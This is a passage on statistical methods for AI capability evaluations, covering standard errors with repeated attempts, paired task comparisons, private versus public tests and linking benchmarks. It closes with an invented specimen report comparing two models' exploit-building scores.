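Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources of uncertainty. For n tasks with K attempts at each, the variance of the average score is

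(V_between + V_within / K) / n

V_between is how much the model's true success rate varies from task to task, and V_within is how much its result varies between attempts at the same task. Running more attempts at each task shrinks only the V_within term.

In Miller's example, the true success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so V_between is 1/12 and V_within is 1/6. The table applies those values to a test with 20 tasks.

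| Attempts per task | Total attempts | True standard error | Standard error if one wrongly treats all attempts as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 11.2 points | 11.2 points |
| 5 | 100 | 7.6 points | 5.0 points |
| 50 | 1,000 | 6.6 points | 1.6 points |

A thousand attempts at these 20 tasks give about as much information as one attempt at each of 58 different tasks. More attempts at the same 20 tasks would never give the equivalent of more than 60.

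This holds if the evaluator wants to know how the model would do on similar tasks that aren't in the test. Sometimes the evaluator only wants to know whether the model's score on these particular tasks has changed. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* calls performance on the wider set of similar tasks "generalized accuracy" and performance on the test's own tasks "benchmark accuracy", and notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

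*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) gives figures that show how much a score's standard error depends on whether the score is meant to describe the same tasks or similar unseen ones. A small coding agent made eight attempts at each of 128 programming tasks, in two sessions of 512 runs. It solved 83 tasks in none of its attempts, 10 in all of them, and 35 in only some, for an overall success rate of 19.5%. Treating the 512 runs in a session as independent gives a standard error of 1.75 percentage points. That is too large for the same tasks, where the variation within tasks implies only 1.0 point, and too small for similar unseen tasks, where the figures imply about 3.0 points.

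A cyber range is a single task, so forty runs of The Last Ones can show which model is better on that network, but not whether it would be better on another. Related tasks, such as SRE-Bench's many variants of the same programs, cause a milder form of this problem. When Miller allowed for related questions in a reading test, the standard error tripled.

Comparing two versions task by task is more precise than comparing only their overall scores. If both versions tend to fail the same tasks, the difference between their scores varies less than either score does. On the 84 tasks of *OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark for programming in a game engine, a task-by-task comparison could typically detect a difference of 9.2 points, while comparing only the overall scores would require a difference of 18.3 points.

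Pairing the results by task could settle the near-tie on CyberGym, where Mythos Preview solved about 20 more of the 1,507 tasks than GPT-5.5. From the totals alone, that difference could easily be due to chance, but it would be statistically significant if one model succeeded where the other failed on no more than about 100 tasks. The totals don't show how many such tasks there were, which is a good reason to publish the result of every task.

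### Private tests and new tests

Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which builds benchmarks, argues in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that governments need their own private tests because models overfit to widely distributed ones. (CAISSI is the new name of CAISI, the US government's testing centre.) NIST has also started a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, though it begins with models that interpret images, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

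However, outsiders have to take private tests on trust, which is part of Anterola and colleagues' case for a common threshold based on a shared range. A second evaluator with access to the tasks can check some of this. The test's owner can also publish a digital fingerprint of the task files before the first run and release the tasks when the test retires, so that anyone can confirm that nobody changed them.

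Using both public and private tasks is better still, if they are equally difficult. Suppose the old version scores 40% on both sets, and the new one scores 65% on the public set and 55% on the private one. The extra 10 points on the public set probably come from contamination, so the best estimate of the real gain is 15 points.

Evaluators can make up for a new test's lack of history by running some of the same models on both that test and an old one. The example below uses three invented models and shows the odds of success after each score.

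| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% (1:1) | 11% (1:8) |
| B | 80% (4:1) | 20% (1:4) |
| C | Not run, because the test is nearly saturated | 50% (1:1) |

From A to B, the odds rose by a factor of 4 on the old test and 2 on the new one, so a change in log-odds on the new test corresponds to twice that change on the old one. From B to C, the odds rose by a factor of 4 on the new test, which corresponds to a factor of 16 on the old one. In log-odds, the step from B to C was therefore twice as large as the step from A to B, although both multiplied the odds by 4 on the test in use at the time.

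With only one model in common, the evaluator would have had to assume that the two tests had the same slope and concluded that the steps were equal. The method needs at least two shared models, and more are better because luck affects every score. Both tests must also measure the same skill. The method could link two exploit benchmarks, but linking CyberGym to ExploitBench would treat causing crashes and building exploits as one ability.

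Evaluators need to do this while the older models are still available. For FrontierCyber they must also keep the old snapshot.

### A specimen report

Heron 3 and Heron 4 are invented models, and so are all the results. A short report on them might read as follows.

Heron 4 is better than Heron 3 at building exploits for known vulnerabilities, with about twice the odds of success. The results do not establish whether it is better at attacking networks, and the evaluators did not test how much it helps novices.

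The evaluators registered the tests and the analysis before they received Heron 4. Both models ran with their safeguards off, in the same scaffold, with the same token budget and no internet access. The targets' normal defences were on.

| Test | Heron 3 | Heron 4 | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private exploit test: 120 vulnerabilities newer than both models' training data, four attempts at each | 30% | 46% | 16 points (9 to 23) |
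| Public exploit test: 200 older vulnerabilities, four attempts at each | 41% | 60% | 19 points (13 to 25) |
| One cyber range without active defenders, 40 runs per model | 12 of 40 | 17 of 40 | 12.5 points (−8 to 33) |

The intervals for the two exploit tests come from comparing the models task by task. The conclusion about exploits holds if either test is left out. Contamination may have added to the gain on the public test, but the difference between the two gains is small enough to be due to chance.

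An attempt on the private test cost $20 with Heron 3 and $30 with Heron 4, so $60 per vulnerability paid for three attempts with Heron 3 or two with Heron 4. On that budget, Heron 3 exploited 42% of the vulnerabilities at least once and Heron 4 exploited 55%, a lead of 13 percentage points at equal cost.

The private test is new, so the evaluators also ran it on Heron 2, which scored 18%. They read 50 failed attempts by each model and found two impossible tasks, which they removed for both models before calculating the scores. The published data include the exact checkpoints, the prompts and the result of every attempt. The private tasks remain secret, but a second evaluator has inspected them and repeated a sample of the runs.
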